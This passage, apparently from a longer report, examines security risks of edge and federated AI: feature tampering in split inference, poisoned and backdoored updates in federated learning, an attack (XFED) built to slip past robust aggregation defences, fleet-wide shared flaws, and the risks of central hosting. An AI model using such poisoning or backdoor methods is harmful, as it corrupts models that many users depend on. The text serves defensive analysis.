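A compromised device in the middle of a chain can change the features before it passes them on, without touching the original picture. The attacker needs access only to the layer on that device. *SHEATH*, by Asif, Kazmi and colleagues, cites an earlier attack of this kind that lowered accuracy by 62% on average.

Their defence relies on a trusted device next in the chain, which receives the same input as the suspect device and recalculates a small part of its output, for example 5 of 64 feature maps. If the two versions differ at all, the trusted device discards the suspect output, keeps its own 5 maps and uses a small trained network to estimate the other 59. This takes less computation than repeating the whole layer.

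An attacker who learns which 5 maps the trusted device checks can evade the check by altering only the others. Choosing the maps at random for each picture would make this harder, but the trusted device would have to store all the filters. Requiring an exact match could also cause false alarms, because different chips may round the same calculation slightly differently.

### Federated learning and poisoned updates

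In federated learning, devices train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to a selection of devices. Each device trains it on local data and returns an update, a set of proposed changes to the weights. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and starts another round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google used this method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and Apple used it for speech recognition in Siri.

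The server has no access to the data behind an update, so a malicious device can send any values. Suppose five devices send changes to one weight of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. The average is 0.11. If an attacker controls the last device and sends 5.00 instead, the average becomes 1.08, almost ten times as large. To shift the average by a chosen amount, the attacker only has to add that amount, multiplied by the number of devices in the round, to the device's update. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) notes that a single device can overwrite the whole shared model in this way if the server uses plain averaging.

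The median, or middle value, resists this. With 5.00 in the list, it is still 0.11. If the attacker sends −5.00 instead, the median falls to 0.10, the lowest the attacker can make it. The attacker would need three of the five devices to control it completely.

Rules that limit the influence of unusual updates are called robust aggregation. Another is norm bounding, which shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.20 in this example, the server would reduce the 5.00 to 0.20, and the average would be 0.124.

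Some of these rules also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking, because an honest device with unusual data can look like an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 devices whose data differed. Plain averaging and norm bounding both gave 86.6% accuracy, and the median gave 84.2%. Krum, which keeps only the single update closest to its neighbours, gave 46.9%.

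Robust aggregation can also conflict with privacy. An update may reveal something about the data that produced it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that gives the server only the sum of all the updates. The server then can't compute a median or easily identify which device sent 5.00.

### How many malicious nodes are realistic

Early experiments often assumed that attackers controlled up to a quarter of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out that for Gboard, with about a billion installations, a quarter would mean 250 million phones. They considered much smaller shares and concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences.

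Their own figures for plain averaging are less reassuring. The table shows the accuracy of three models when 0.1% of devices trained on false data and when 0.01% sent specially constructed updates.

| Task | No attack | False data, 0.1% of devices | Constructed updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
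| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

In a fleet of a million devices, 0.01% is 100 devices. If an attacker can take 10 points off a model's accuracy with 100 phones, the attack is cheap. With robust aggregation, however, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of devices were malicious.

Those attacks tried to make the model worse in general. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors instead in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They simulated 100 devices and made 1% to 10% of them malicious. The server picked 10 devices at random in each round, so a single malicious device would take part in about one round in ten. The devices had different data, computing speeds and connections, as real ones do.

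Several backdoor attacks succeeded almost every time under the more idealised conditions of earlier research, but results varied widely under realistic conditions. Several attacks still worked well on images and text, but some of them mostly failed on two sets of tabular records. Adding more malicious devices did not reliably make attacks more successful. One attack on shopping records reached a high success rate only at a setting where the model's normal accuracy collapsed, which an operator would probably notice.

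Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers have overstated the risk, though they still regard backdoors as a real threat. Their tests used plain averaging with no defence, which fairly reflects current practice, since only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they list offer a robust aggregation rule.

A different recent attack targets systems that do have defences. Earlier attackers had to coordinate their devices so that the poisoned updates agreed, and the network traffic this required could expose them. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack that needs no coordination. Each infected device calculates an honest update and then shifts it in a direction fixed in advance. The device sets the size of the shift according to how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds, so that the result looks like a normal update. The attack got past eight defences in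 tests on six datasets.

That weakens the conclusion of Shejwalkar and colleagues, but the attacker still needs to control many devices. Mouri and colleagues note that earlier attacks typically needed about 20% of all devices, or 200,000 in a fleet of a million. They expect malware to provide a large share of these without any contact between the infected devices. They acknowledge that the server can limit the damage if it has a small trusted dataset to compare updates with, but object that this violates the principle that the server holds no client data. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by collecting the dataset from its own test devices.

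*Beyond Corner Patches* describes backdoors as harder to plant in federated learning than in centralised training, because the attacker knows neither how the server combines updates nor which devices it will select. A model trained in a data centre and then shipped to devices is not exposed to poisoned updates from those devices.

### One model on a thousand devices

A larger fleet gives attackers more devices to try. If each of 1,000 devices has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This matters a great deal if one device is enough for the attacker's purpose, such as stealing a model that all the devices share or getting into the network behind them.

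A single compromised device matters less if it affects only its own user. In a fleet of 1,000 devices, each with a 0.1% chance of compromise per year, one user is affected per year on average. A central server with 1,000 users and the same chance of compromise has the same average, but it will almost certainly get through the year, and all 1,000 users are affected if it does not.

The weak point of this calculation is that it assumes the risks are independent. Devices in a fleet usually have the same software and model, and often the same factory settings. If the only danger is a flaw they all share, either all 1,000 devices are compromised or none are. A 0.1% chance that somebody finds and exploits that flaw in a year is therefore a 0.1% chance of losing the whole fleet, whereas with independent risks the chance of losing even ten devices would be roughly one in ten million.

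Identical models create this kind of link even when the software around them is sound. An adversarial example depends on the model's weights, so an attacker can prepare it once and use it on every copy. A universal perturbation is more convenient because it works on most inputs as well as most devices. Shipping a few differently compressed versions would add little protection, since adversarial examples often transfer between them. Models trained separately with different architectures would protect better, but the maker would have to test and maintain each one.

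A hosted model has the same problem, since one successful prompt or picture works for every user who sends it. But its operator can protect all users by replacing the model once.

### Updates, logs and physical access

A fix for an edge model protects only the devices that install it. If half of the devices still without the fix install it each month, 125 out of 1,000 are still exposed after three months and about 16 after six. Some may miss it because they are switched off, disconnected or forgotten. Updating carefully also means keeping the old model until the new one has passed its checks, so the device needs room for both. A microcontroller with 1 MB of flash may not have enough.

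Fast automatic updates can also spread a bad update to every device. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was an accident, but an attacker who stole the keys a manufacturer uses to approve updates could install a backdoored model across a fleet just as quickly. Sending an update to a small group of devices first limits the damage from mistakes and gives the manufacturer time to notice an attack.

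The maker may also never learn that somebody is attacking a device. A small sensor has little space for logs, and many owners choose local processing so that nobody else sees their data. The maker could have devices report simple totals, such as the number of low-confidence answers per day. This would reveal some attacks on devices in use, but not experiments on a device that an attacker has bought and disconnected.

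Cameras and sensors in public places are at greater risk because people can physically reach them. An attacker can take one off a wall, study it and return it with altered software. Devices can check at start-up that their software is approved, but their owner also needs a way to notice when one has gone missing for a day.

In September 2024, the FBI, the US National Security Agency and the US Cyber National Mission Force published an advisory about a network of hijacked devices controlled by a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group. In June 2024, the network contained more than 260,000 devices, including home routers, storage drives and cameras. According to the agencies, manufacturers were probably still supporting many of them, so available updates had not been enough to protect them.

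The advisory does not report any attack on AI models. The intruders wanted the devices' internet connections so they could flood other systems with traffic and hide the source of their attacks. An intruder with that much control over a camera could usually also replace or switch off its model. The case is good evidence that attackers can take over as many devices as federated poisoning requires, although these devices were many different products rather than a single fleet.

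Governments have begun to require better support. Under the text adopted in 2024, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of most connected products to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. This duty applies from December 2027, and a duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities applies from September 2026. British law has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024. It also requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates, but sets no minimum period.

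Such laws suit ordinary software flaws better than weaknesses in a model. A programmer can completely fix a faulty password check, but retraining a model to resist a newly discovered adversarial pattern may lower its accuracy on normal inputs, and another pattern will probably work.

### The case against central hosting

Hosting a model in a data centre avoids many of these problems, but it lets attackers reach the model from anywhere. Anyone with an account or a stolen password can send it prompts or pictures. A factory sensor with no internet connection is out of reach for nearly all of these people. To attack it, someone has to enter the building, to compromise a machine on the same local network, or to obtain an identical sensor and then get an altered input in front of the real one.

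A central service also collects data from all its users in one place. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. This exposure did not require an attack on the model. An intruder in a provider's database might get the conversations of millions of people, whereas a thief who steals a phone gets only one person's. Split inference only partly avoids this concentration, since the server may be able to rebuild prompts or pictures from the features it receives.

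The staff and software that run a central service are also shared points of failure. An insider who can replace the hosted model can change its behaviour for every user at once, whereas tampering with one camera affects only that camera. Large providers can afford better security than most device makers, which makes such an attack less likely but does not reduce its scale.

Outages spread in the same way. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon Web Services disrupted online services around the world, including Amazon's Ring cameras and Alexa assistant. Operators can run copies of a model in several regions, at extra cost, but those copies may still share a login system or receive the same faulty update. A camera that runs its own model can keep detecting people during an outage, although its alerts may not reach the owner's phone until the service returns.
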